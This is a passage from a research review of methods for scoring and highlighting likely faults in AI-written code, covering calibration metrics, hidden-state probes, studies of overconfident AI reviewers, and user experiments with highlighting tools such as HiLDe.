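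Calibration is a separate question. If a tool gives a 20% chance of a fault to each of 100 lines, about 20 of them should turn out to be faulty. Gros and Devanbu used these formulas:

```
Brier score         B     = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²
Reference score     B_ref = r × (1 − r)
Brier skill score   BSS   = (B_ref − B) / B_ref
Calibration error   ECE   = Σ (n_k / N) × |actual_k − predicted_k|
```

Here *N* is the number of lines, *pᵢ* is the predicted probability that line *i* is faulty, and *oᵢ* is 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it isn't. The *Brier score* is the average squared error, so lower is better. When faults are rare, a tool can get a low score just by predicting a tiny probability for every line.

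The *Brier skill score* corrects for this by comparing the tool with a baseline that predicts the overall fault rate, *r*, for every line. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. Gros and Devanbu mention a convention from other kinds of forecasting that any score above 0.05 is useful.

To calculate the *expected calibration error*, researchers sort the predictions into buckets, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bucket, they find the gap between the average prediction and the share of lines that were faulty. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of lines in each bucket.

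Suppose three tools score the digit-shifting function, where only line 3 is faulty:

| Line | Faulty? | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | No | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Brier skill score** | | 0.61 | 0 | −0.70 |
| **Calibration error** | | 0.22 | 0 | 0.48 |

Tool A's squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.09, which add up to 0.31. Dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.062. One line in five is faulty, so the reference score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The skill score is therefore (0.16 − 0.062) / 0.16, or about 0.61.

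A tool can have a low calibration error simply because all its predictions are close to the average. Tool B gives each of the five lines a score of 0.2, and one of them is faulty, so its calibration error is zero. But its scores are useless to a reviewer because they don't show which line to check. Tool A has a calibration error of 0.22 but ranks the faulty line first. Five lines are far too few to judge calibration in practice, but the same problem occurs with thousands.

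Tool C also puts line 3 at the top, but its probabilities are much too high. *Platt rescaling* can correct this kind of error. It replaces each score *s* with a new probability:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))
```

The numbers *a* and *b* come from fitting the formula to examples where the faults are known. With *a* = 6.5 and *b* = −5.45, tool C's scores become 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.18 and 0.29, which are almost the same as tool A's.

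Rescaling normally leaves the order of the lines unchanged, so it doesn't help a tool that only flags the highest-scoring lines. Rescaling matters when the reviewer sees the probability, or when the tool's builder wants to weigh the chance of a fault against the time it takes to check.

### Results for GPT-4o's code

Gros and Devanbu fitted both the probes and the rescaling on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every program had been in the test set. For lines of code by GPT-4o, they found:

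| Source of the score | AUC | Skill before rescaling | Skill after rescaling | Calibration error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Five sampled versions | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Probability stated by GPT-4o | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe on the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

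Choosing a method by calibration error alone would have meant choosing generation probability, which had the lowest error after rescaling but was the worst source in the table by AUC and skill. Like tool B, it ended up giving nearly every line the average probability. The stated probabilities had the highest calibration error but were much better at finding faults.

Only the probes had positive skill before rescaling. The other methods need some labelled examples before their numbers are much use as probabilities, although fitting *a* and *b* takes far fewer examples than training a probe.

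The larger probe was only slightly better than the smaller one. This is encouraging because the 0.5-billion-parameter model could not have solved most of these problems itself. The probes did better on code by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with skill scores of 0.31 and 0.33 after rescaling. Gros and Devanbu think this is largely because a weaker model makes more mistakes, and perhaps more obvious ones. If so, probes may do worse on code from today's models, which make fewer mistakes.

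### Transfer to real projects

Those results come from probes trained and tested on a mixture of all four sets of problems, but a builder will usually have to apply a probe to code unlike its training data. To test this case, Gros and Devanbu trained their probes on three sets and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the skill scores for lines of GPT-4o's code after rescaling with labelled examples from the fourth set.

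| Source of the score | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | GitHub functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Five sampled versions | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Probability stated by GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Probe, 7 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The best probe skill score on the GitHub functions was 0.08, compared with 0.22 on the mixture. GPT-4o's stated probabilities worked well on the shortest exercises but were almost useless on the GitHub functions. Comparing sampled versions gave the best result on those functions, 0.19. Gros and Devanbu suggest that this is because models learn from so much GitHub code that variation between samples is a good guide to what they have learned. The weak labels for these functions are another reason for caution,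 because they often mark any difference from the original code, and sampling also measures differences.

Part of the probes' success on the mixture may have come from recognising which dataset a program belonged to rather than from finding faulty lines. The researchers' counts imply that about half the tokens in the GitHub functions were labelled faulty, compared with about 2% in HumanEval+. A scorer that gave every token the average fault rate for its dataset would have a skill score of about 0.06 for tokens, even though it could not distinguish between tokens in the same program. The probes scored 0.14 and 0.17 on the same measure.

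### Results for newer models

GPT-4o is an old model. Most of the 2026 studies of newer models score a whole program or change, but they test similar methods and find some of the same problems.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

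| Model | Average estimate | Changes that worked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three were far too optimistic, and their estimates hardly distinguished good changes from bad ones. Platt rescaling reduced the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUC was still only 0.58.

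Telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate raised the AUC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, but did not raise it for GPT. With 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. The average cost rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per change. In one task, a change added a field to a list of data to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the output. It gave the change a 25% chance, and the change failed. An explanation of the suspected bug would also be more useful to a human reviewer than a number.

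More recent models still accept many faulty changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three models as judges of changes that 35 coding agents had written for 250 software issues. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the changes that failed their tests, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. The judges were more likely to accept a failed change if it came from a stronger agent, so the remaining mistakes may become harder for an AI reviewer to spot as agents improve.

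Probes on newer models have a different weakness, which is that they work less well on programming languages they weren't trained on. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used probes to predict whether programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b would pass their tests. When they trained and tested a probe on the same language, its average AUC was 0.88 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.86 for gpt-oss. When they moved it between Python, C++ and Java, the figures fell to 0.79 and 0.69. The probability that Qwen3-Coder gave to "Yes" when asked if a program was correct had an AUC of about 0.76 in both cases.

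Much of this accuracy came from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, after a change of language, every method had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.64. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that a probe can predict from the prompt alone whether a program will be correct. That could help a team decide which changes to review first, but it can't show which line is wrong.

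Klassert tested individual lines, using labels from automatic repairs much as Gros and Devanbu did. Across correct and faulty programs together, the probes had AUCs of about 0.72 to 0.76, close to the results for GPT-4o. But faulty lines were rare, making up 1.2% of Qwen3-Coder's lines and 0.3% of gpt-oss's in a version of the data limited to small faults. When the probes classified each of these lines as faulty or not, their F1 scores were below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With so many correct lines, even a fairly low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than hits.

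The probes were more useful on programs already known to be faulty. At least one of the three highest-scoring lines was faulty in 81% of Qwen3-Coder's programs and 71% of gpt-oss's, compared with 59% and 38% for three lines chosen at random. Klassert therefore proposes first finding the programs that are likely to be wrong and then ranking the lines inside them. The 81% figure applies only if the first step makes no mistakes, so a complete system would do worse.

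Better rescaling can also make the probabilities more accurate. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models on tasks such as repairing bugs and security faults. Scores based on smaller parts of the output had lower calibration error than a single score for the whole sequence, and a local form of Platt rescaling reduced the error further. The improvement held across a wider range of probabilities, so it probably didn't come just from giving every output the average probability.

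### Scores available for closed models

Many developers use closed models, which run on a company's servers and return only what the company chooses to provide. Gros and Devanbu note that some of these services withhold generation probabilities. Users also have no access to the hidden states. A tool can still request several versions of the code or ask for a probability per line. It can also run a small open model on the finished code and apply a probe to that model's hidden states. An edit model needs only the generated code and a record of what programmers did to it.

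Sampling five extra versions is practical for a short completion, and sampling had the best results on functions from real projects. It is harder to use for an agent's change. Each run in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues could take about 15 minutes, so five more would be slow and expensive, and the resulting changes might edit different files and be difficult to compare line by line. Asking a model to look for faults in the finished change is more practical, provided the builder treats any probability it gives as a rough ranking until they have checked it against their own code.

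## Showing highlights that a programmer can act on

Even an accurate score helps only if the programmer notices the highlight, understands it and changes the right code. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether highlighting uncertain tokens helps programmers, using code that OpenAI's Codex wrote in 2022. They knew of no earlier experiment on this question.

### Three tasks and three displays

Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each repaired three pieces of Python code. Half of them had used Python for more than five years, but 16 had never used an AI completion tool. The tasks came from LeetCode, a website where people practise for job interviews, and the researchers deliberately chose completions with errors:

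- *Ugly Number* should report whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. The overall logic was sound, but the code had the wrong function name and used keywords that don't exist in Python.
- *Base 7* should write a number in base 7. The code added an extra 0 to every result.
- *Most Common Word* should find the most frequent word in a text, leaving out banned words. The code misnamed a type and misused a library function.

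Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens that had a low generation probability, and one with highlights from an edit model. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and the display used for each. The programmers had ten minutes per task and could run a set of tests at any time.

To build the edit model, the researchers had six other programmers per task repair the same completions. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed or deleted, which came to 203 characters across the three tasks. For a fair comparison, they also highlighted tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, a cutoff that gave a similar total of 205 characters.

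The two methods marked very different code. Low generation probability often picked out harmless words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, along with new variable names and even a comment. The edit model mostly marked errors. In Base 7, it highlighted only the unwanted `0`.

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
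| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were faster with the edit model's highlights than with those based on generation probability (p = 0.003). They were also faster than programmers with no highlights, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066), and they added significantly fewer characters. The differences in tests passed look large but were not significant (p = 0.145), so the experiment doesn't show that highlights made the finished code more correct.

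Highlights based on generation probability had no measurable benefit over no highlights. One participant remembered seeing a highlight every two or three lines and ignoring them completely. The edit model's highlights did better, but on average participants rated their usefulness as only about neutral. The highlights showed where to look but not what was wrong. One participant couldn't tell whether to delete the marked code or add something to it, or whether the whole line was wrong.

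Participants also ranked the three tools, and 13 of the 30 put the edit model's version first. These rankings are hard to interpret because people often judged the code rather than the highlights. One person ranked the edit model's version last "by a long shot" and preferred the tool that had given them working Python, although that difference came from the task, not the highlights. Anyone testing a display should ask about the highlights separately.

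### The effect of the highlight itself

Programmers changed far more of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, partly because the model chose tokens that people tend to change anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore checked whether participants changed the same tokens when they saw no highlights.

| Tokens chosen by | Left unchanged without highlights | Left unchanged with highlights |
|---|---|---|
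| Low generation probability | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| Edit model | 53.5% | 35.3% |

The gap between the two sets of tokens was 39 percentage points with highlights and 23 points without them. About three fifths of the gap therefore came from the choice of tokens, and the rest from highlighting them.

People changed 46.5% of the edit model's tokens without highlighting and 64.7% with it. For tokens with a low generation probability, highlighting raised the share only from 23.2% to 26.1%. People seem to respond to a highlight when they can see something worth changing. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and changing a token doesn't always correct it.

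### Why a real tool may do worse

The edit model was based on people repairing the same three completions, so its highlights were close to an answer key, which a real tool would not have. The experiment shows what good highlights might achieve, but not whether a tool can produce them for new code. The probes from Gros and Devanbu, for example, did much worse on unfamiliar code.

The ten-minute limit also makes the results harder to interpret. It cut off 70% of participants with no highlights, 70% with highlights based on generation probability, and 44% with highlights from the edit model. The researchers recorded ten minutes for anyone who ran out of time, so the true differences in speed were probably larger. The limit also lowered the pass rates. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished early passed all the tests, so the pass rates for those tasks partly measure who finished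 in time.

The errors also differed from many that reviewers face now. Codex's code failed the supplied tests, so participants knew something was wrong and had to find it. The experiment was not designed to study silent defects, but one appeared in Base 7.

### How correcting the highlighted code can leave an error

This short function illustrates the problem:

```
1  def to_base_7(num):
2      sign = "-" if num < 0 else ""
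3      num = abs(num)
4      digits = "0"
5      while num > 0:
6          digits = str(num % 7) + digits
7          num = num // 7
8      return sign + digits
```

In base 7, the number 10 is `13`, meaning one seven and three ones. The function starts with the `0` on line 4, adds a 3 and then a 1 to the front, and returns `130`. Suppose a tool highlights that `0` and the programmer deletes it, leaving an empty string. The function now correctly returns `13` for 10 and `202` for 100, and it will pass any test that uses a whole number other than zero.

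For zero, however, the loop never runs, so the function returns an empty string instead of `0`, even though the programmer has corrected the highlighted character and passed the tests. In the experiment, too, deleting the highlighted `0` was enough to pass all the supplied tests but left the code wrong in one edge case.

Three of the nine people who had the edit model's highlights on this task made that mistake, as did three of the ten with highlights based on generation probability and two of the eleven with no highlights. The three with the edit model's highlights submitted their faulty code after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 and 7.53 minutes for those who made the mistake in the other two groups. One convincing highlight may have encouraged them to stop early, but only eight people made the mistake, so the evidence is weak.

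For missing code like this, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting a mark in the margin or showing a possible addition in faint text. A short message such as "Returns an empty string for 0" could also help, because the programmer would know exactly what to check and could confirm it by running the function once. But a tool has to identify the fault to write that message, and a risk score alone doesn't reveal it.

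### Tokens, lines or the whole answer

After the tasks, the researchers showed participants pictures of other possible displays. Most disliked a single score for the whole completion. One saw little difference between 80% and 90%, and another said a low score would make them discard the code and write it themselves. Participants preferred highlights on tokens, but some worried about too much colour on the screen. A few suggested marking a line, or a block of code that does one job.

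Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, had already explored marking whole lines. They held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff at a large technology company. Participants saw AI-written code with a wavy underline on each line where the model's confidence was low. They thought this would help draw their attention to poor code but wanted more information about what was wrong.

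A score for a larger piece of code can still help someone decide how carefully to review it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, showed 12 developers mock-ups of several displays for GitHub Copilot, including one that indicated how familiar the model was with the kind of code in a file. One developer said low familiarity would make them more careful, but another worried that people might reject good code because of it.

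The developers were less sure about a confidence score for a whole suggestion. One pointed out that a suggestion with a score of 20% might still save them time, even if they needed to change five lines. That developer said token highlights would help them decide which parts of the logic to check closely.

For errors like the ones in this report, a line or expression is probably the best size for a highlight. A programmer can't judge the `<=` in the timetable code without seeing what it compares, and if the whole function were highlighted, they would have to search for the operator. *TokenScope* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting generated code that similarly matches token scores to larger parts of the program's structure.

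Some changes are easier to understand as a picture. *Rasoi* (2026) presents a tool that visualizes how an agent has changed a program's structure. Ten of 12 participants agreed that the tool made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, while only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. This combination is promising, but the silent-defect experiment showed that people can feel confident and still miss an error.

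### When marking uncertainty makes people less careful

A much larger experiment outside programming suggests that highlighting uncertain words can have the wrong effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI system, which got four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

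The researchers divided participants into four equal groups. One saw no information about uncertainty, another saw a single score for each answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw words shaded red according to their generation probability, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
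| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI, but it did not make them more accurate. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked on a link to check the answer only 31.8% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information.

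One possible explanation is that marking a few words made the rest of the answer look safe. The experiment did not test this directly, and the task differed a lot from reviewing code. Participants were not medical experts and couldn't run the answer to see whether it worked. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that showing uncertainty will make people more cautious.

The meaning of a highlight matters too. *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", tested highlights on the facts that supported an AI model's answer. People checking answers to arithmetic and reading questions finished about 15 seconds faster with these highlights than people who saw the same kind of reasoning without them. They correctly judged 84% of right answers, compared with 79% without highlights, but only 55% of wrong answers, compared with 72%.

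These highlights pointed to evidence for the answer, so it makes sense that they made people more likely to believe it. A review tool could easily confuse people if it used the same colour to mark evidence that the code works and code that may be wrong.

### Shading or numbers

Almost all participants in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues disliked seeing exact probabilities. They found the numbers hard to interpret and didn't want to spend time on them while coding. Several liked darker and lighter highlights, which could help them decide what to check first in a long piece of code. Anaya González and colleagues use this kind of shading in HiLDe, where a darker red means the model was less certain.

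Others have asked for more detail. One participant in Sun and colleagues' workshops suggested a percentage, or green, yellow and red zones to show what to fix first. Some also wanted to know what the uncertainty was about, since code can be correct but slow. The developers Wang and colleagues interviewed found numbers hard to interpret without more context.

Two or three levels of shading are a reasonable compromise. They show which code to check first and don't suggest more precision than the score has. Shading also depends less on good calibration, because the tool only has to rank the lines correctly.

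Even simple shading needs a short introduction. Some participants mistook tokens marked as uncertain for definite errors and wondered why the AI would show code it "knew" was wrong. A builder could explain that a highlight means "check this" and that code without one may still contain mistakes.

### Explaining what to check

Programmers in both design studies asked why the tool had marked a piece of code. Workshop participants suggested showing which part of the request the code was meant to satisfy, or which earlier lines had caused the uncertainty. They also wanted to run the uncertain part on its own and see the result.

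That last idea seems especially useful for silent defects. Beside the `<=` in the timetable code, a tool could show the question "Should a class that ends at 10:00 merge with one that starts at 10:00?" and offer to run that case. This would help a programmer who had never thought of testing it. The result would also give them evidence they could check themselves, which matters because a wrong explanation can mislead people, as in the experiment on AI-written assertions.

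There is little direct evidence on how explanations affect code review. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) compared three displays in an experiment with 34 people. Each participant reviewed nine real changes to Python programs, all with fewer than 55 changed lines, and decided whether to accept them. OpenAI's GPT-4o had recommended accepting or rejecting each change.

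For three of the changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For three others, they also saw a list of comments. For the remaining three, they saw both, plus highlights on the relevant code, and could hover over a highlight to read a detailed explanation.

| Display | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Agreed with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 seconds |
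| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 seconds |
| Comments, highlights and explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 seconds |

People trusted the AI most when they had highlights and explanations, but they agreed with it most when they had comments alone. Only two of these differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons: trust was higher with the full display than with the recommendation alone, and agreement was higher with comments than with the recommendation alone. The differences in time were not significant.

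The AI's recommendation always matched what the project had decided, so every disagreement with it counted as a mistake. By that standard, adding highlights and explanations to the comments did not help people make better decisions and may have made their decisions worse. A fault in the random assignment also made some changes appear more often with one display than another, which could have affected the results.

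Because the experiment included no wrong recommendations, it can't show whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the full display gave people more reasons to question the AI. This could be useful when the AI is wrong, but someone would have to test it.

The amount of text may also have been a problem. The comments averaged 320 words per change and the explanations added another 473, for fewer than 55 changed lines. Wordiness was a common complaint in the survey by Newman and colleagues. One sentence about the suspected fault, with an input that would reveal it, might be more useful than several paragraphs, but this experiment did not test such a short explanation.

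### Offering other code

A tool can also suggest a replacement for the highlighted code. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants a design that listed other possible tokens when they moved the cursor over a highlight. Most didn't find this helpful, because they could correct a single token faster by typing. They were more interested in alternatives for a whole line or block.

Participants in the workshops by Sun and colleagues also wanted to see other versions of the code. Some hoped another of the model's suggestions would suit them better, and one wanted to know whether the code was written for readability or speed. For choices like these, a tool needs to explain how the alternatives differ, as HiLDe does.

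An alternative can also help a programmer fix an error quickly, but the programmer should still see the reason for the change. If a tool offered to replace the `0` in the Base 7 function with an empty string, a programmer could accept the suggestion and pass the tests without thinking about zero. Showing the results for 10 and 0 before and after the change would reveal both the improvement and the new error.

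### Letting programmers adjust the highlights

Several participants in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted a slider or a few buttons to control how sensitive the highlighting was. This makes sense, because someone checking a payment system may accept more false alarms than someone writing a quick prototype. The same participants generally found it distracting when highlights changed automatically as they edited the code, and they suggested a button to update the highlights when they were ready.

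Too many controls can become a burden. Some developers in the study by Wang and colleagues said that setting limits on Copilot would make it more predictable and help them trust it. But one said that a slider for choosing which code the model could use might take more time than it saved, and another wanted ready-made settings for people who didn't understand the options. Wang and colleagues recommend simple defaults.

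Dismissing a highlight is a simpler kind of control. In HiLDe, a programmer can turn off highlighting for a token after looking at it, so the display doesn't keep drawing attention to code they have already checked. A team would also benefit from recording who dismissed a highlight and why, so that a later reviewer doesn't mistake a dismissed line for one the tool never highlighted.

Letting people adjust the highlighting with a slider doesn't solve the problem of misplaced trust. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw shaded words could set how uncertain a word had to be before the interface emphasised it. They still agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no shading, and their answers were no more accurate.

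## Flagging choices that have significant alternatives

Code can work correctly and still contain a poor choice, such as using SHA-256 to store passwords. In May 2025, Anaya González and colleagues first presented HiLDe (short for "human-in-the-loop decoding"), a tool meant to direct programmers to critical decisions like this one. HiLDe lets the programmer see and change some of the choices made during *decoding*, the process of choosing one token after another.

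### How HiLDe finds a critical decision

HiLDe completes code at the programmer's cursor. For each completion, it follows these steps:

1. A language model writes the completion, always choosing the most probable token. At each step, HiLDe also saves the next most probable tokens as alternatives.
2. For each alternative, the same model continues from that token to the end of the line. This gives a preview of how the line would have looked.
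3. A second, smaller model compares the preview with the original code. It labels the difference *significant*, *minor* or *incorrect*, gives it an importance score between 0 and 1, and writes a short explanation and a longer one.
4. HiLDe combines the probabilities and importance scores into one score for each token, and highlights the tokens with high scores.

A decision is critical if it has a significant alternative. Minor alternatives change only the style, and incorrect ones don't work. In the password example, `md5` and `scrypt` are significant alternatives to `sha256`, while `hash` is incorrect.

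A programmer who opens a highlight sees the previews with the short explanations beside them. If they choose one, the model rewrites the completion from that token onwards. Early users didn't expect later lines to change too, so HiLDe generates ten continuations and keeps the one most similar to the original. Still, some people in the experiment lost choices they had already made further down and had to make them again.

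### Entropy and the correction

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

```
H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ
```

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and 2 if four tokens each have a probability of 0.25.

Entropy has the same weakness as the plain probability highlights that did not help programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment. HiLDe therefore adjusts each alternative's probability according to its importance before calculating the entropy. Anaya González and colleagues call the result *corrected entropy*.

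They describe the correction in words and do not print the exact formula. One simple version would multiply each alternative's probability by its importance score, leave the chosen token's probability as it is, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This invented example applies it to two tokens in the line `digest = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()`, each with three alternatives:

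| | Variable name `digest` | Hashing function `sha256` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Probability of each alternative | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Entropy** | **2.00** | **1.36** |
| Importance score of each alternative | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Chosen token after the correction | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Each alternative after the correction | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| **Corrected entropy** | **0.77** | **1.29** |

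For the variable name, each alternative's probability falls to 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The four values then add up to 0.2875, and dividing by that total gives 0.87 for `digest` and 0.04 for each other name. The correction leaves the hashing function with higher entropy than the name, reversing their original order. With a cutoff of 1, HiLDe would highlight only the hashing function.

This version would still miss a bad choice that the model makes almost every time. If `sha256` had a probability of 0.97 and each alternative 0.01, the corrected entropy would be only 0.22. Multiplying by ten times the importance score would raise it to 1.10, but would also raise the variable name's value back to 1.92. Anaya González and colleagues tried different settings until HiLDe consistently highlighted only a handful of tokens. Someone building a similar tool would have to do the same, and should also check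 how many critical decisions their settings miss, which the HiLDe experiment didn't measure.

### The security experiment

Eighteen people took part, 16 of them students. Each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion assistant, and had 15 minutes for each task. The four tasks were:

- **User registration (Python):** hash a password, create a pair of cryptographic keys, and store the user's details in a database.
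- **Restricted folder (Python):** read a file only if it is inside `/safedir`, as in one of the tasks Perry and colleagues used.
- **Random numbers (C):** write three random numbers to a file.
- **User input (C):** ask for a name and store it in a record.

The ordinary assistant used the same model to write code. It could show up to five versions of the whole completion, one at a time, but had no highlights or explanations. The researchers asked participants to submit code they would be comfortable putting in a public repository and did not tell them to focus on security. On average, participants rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5.

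| | HiLDe | Ordinary assistant | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 | 0.01 |
| Share of the 42 intentional security repairs | 71% | 29% | – |
| Average time before accepting a completion | 76 seconds | 36 seconds | < 0.001 |
| Average time per task | 8.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 0.053 |
| Confidence in the solution, from 1 to 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

Participants passed all the supplied tests in 70 of the 72 tasks, so almost all of these vulnerabilities were silent defects. The clearest difference was in password storage. Everyone who used the ordinary assistant for that task hashed the password insecurely, and in the logs the assistant suggested only SHA-256 without a *salt* (random data that makes identical passwords produce different hashes). HiLDe also offered `scrypt` and `pbkdf2_hmac`.

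Reported workload did not differ significantly between HiLDe and the ordinary assistant on any of the five measures. That's encouraging, but a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest difference. Three participants found HiLDe's highlights and alternatives overwhelming at times, and several preferred the ordinary assistant when they wanted a quick answer.

Participants were about equally confident with both assistants, even though the code they wrote with HiLDe still had more than two vulnerabilities on average. The paper's result on trust is too inconsistent to rely on. According to the text, participants trusted AI-generated code significantly more with HiLDe, but the printed averages are lower with HiLDe (3.39) than with the other assistant (3.72).

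The tasks also suited HiLDe because the researchers chose ones where the model was likely to write insecure code and had slightly adjusted the second model's instructions to bring out security decisions. A version for efficiency or maintainability would need new instructions and its own test.

### What may have caused the improvement

HiLDe's users got highlights, alternatives and explanations together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. The ordinary assistant also offered alternatives, but participants often found them too similar to be useful or couldn't tell which was better. One participant looked through several ways of reading input in C, including safe ones, and still accepted an insecure one. They had heard that `scanf` might not be secure, but decided it didn't matter for the task.

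Five people also wrongly assumed that code appearing in several of the ordinary assistant's alternatives was the standard way of doing things. An interface that shows programmers several samples could therefore make a common mistake look more trustworthy.

A participant using HiLDe noticed a highlight on `scanf`, which prompted them to open the alternatives. They chose `fgets` because an explanation beside it helped them see that it limits how many characters the program reads. This limit prevents a long input from overwriting other data in memory.

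A follow-up experiment could give one group only highlights, another only explained alternatives they can open on any token, and a third both. It could also include a conventional security scanner, which flags known risky functions such as `scanf` without using probabilities. If the scanner did as well, most of HiLDe's extra computation would be unnecessary for security work.

### A partial fix can look complete

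HiLDe's users did no better on one vulnerability. In the restricted-folder task, many chose `os.path.abspath`, which blocks tricks like `/safedir/../secrets` by resolving any `..` in a path.

Checking the path with `os.path.abspath` doesn't stop a *symbolic link*, a special file that points to another location. If `/safedir/report` is a link to `/home/secrets`, `os.path.abspath` still returns `/safedir/report`, so the program accepts it. `os.path.realpath` would follow the link and return the real location. Nobody using HiLDe made this change, but one person using the ordinary assistant fixed the whole problem after reading documentation elsewhere.

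One success is too little to show that HiLDe made people less likely to find the full fix. But a list of alternatives could plausibly have this effect, because a programmer who picks the safest option on the list may assume that nothing safer exists. A better explanation would also state what the option doesn't protect against, for example "Blocks `..` but not symbolic links".

### Why agents need a different method

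HiLDe's method is too slow to apply directly to an agent's work. In a later version of their paper, Anaya González and colleagues report that a single completion can require hundreds of model calls and that HiLDe takes about ten times as long as an ordinary assistant. They suggest skipping unimportant tokens and running more of the calls in parallel, but a change of several hundred lines would still need far more calls than a short completion. Many closed models also don't provide the probabilities that HiLDe needs.

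The important decisions in a large change may not correspond to any one token either. *co-active ai-assisted programming* (Polikarpova, 2026), a talk by one of HiLDe's creators, gives an example. A programmer asks an agent to move a data pipeline from local files to Google's BigQuery database, skims the agent's plan and approves it. The resulting code is almost right, but its queries read more of each table than they need, which makes them expensive to run. The plan never presented this as a decision, and highlighting a token in a query wouldn't make the decision obvious.

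### Asking about decisions before the agent writes code

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that instead puts design decisions to the programmer as yes-or-no questions. For a website that manages papers submitted to a conference, one question might be "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The team behind Aporia includes three of HiLDe's four creators.

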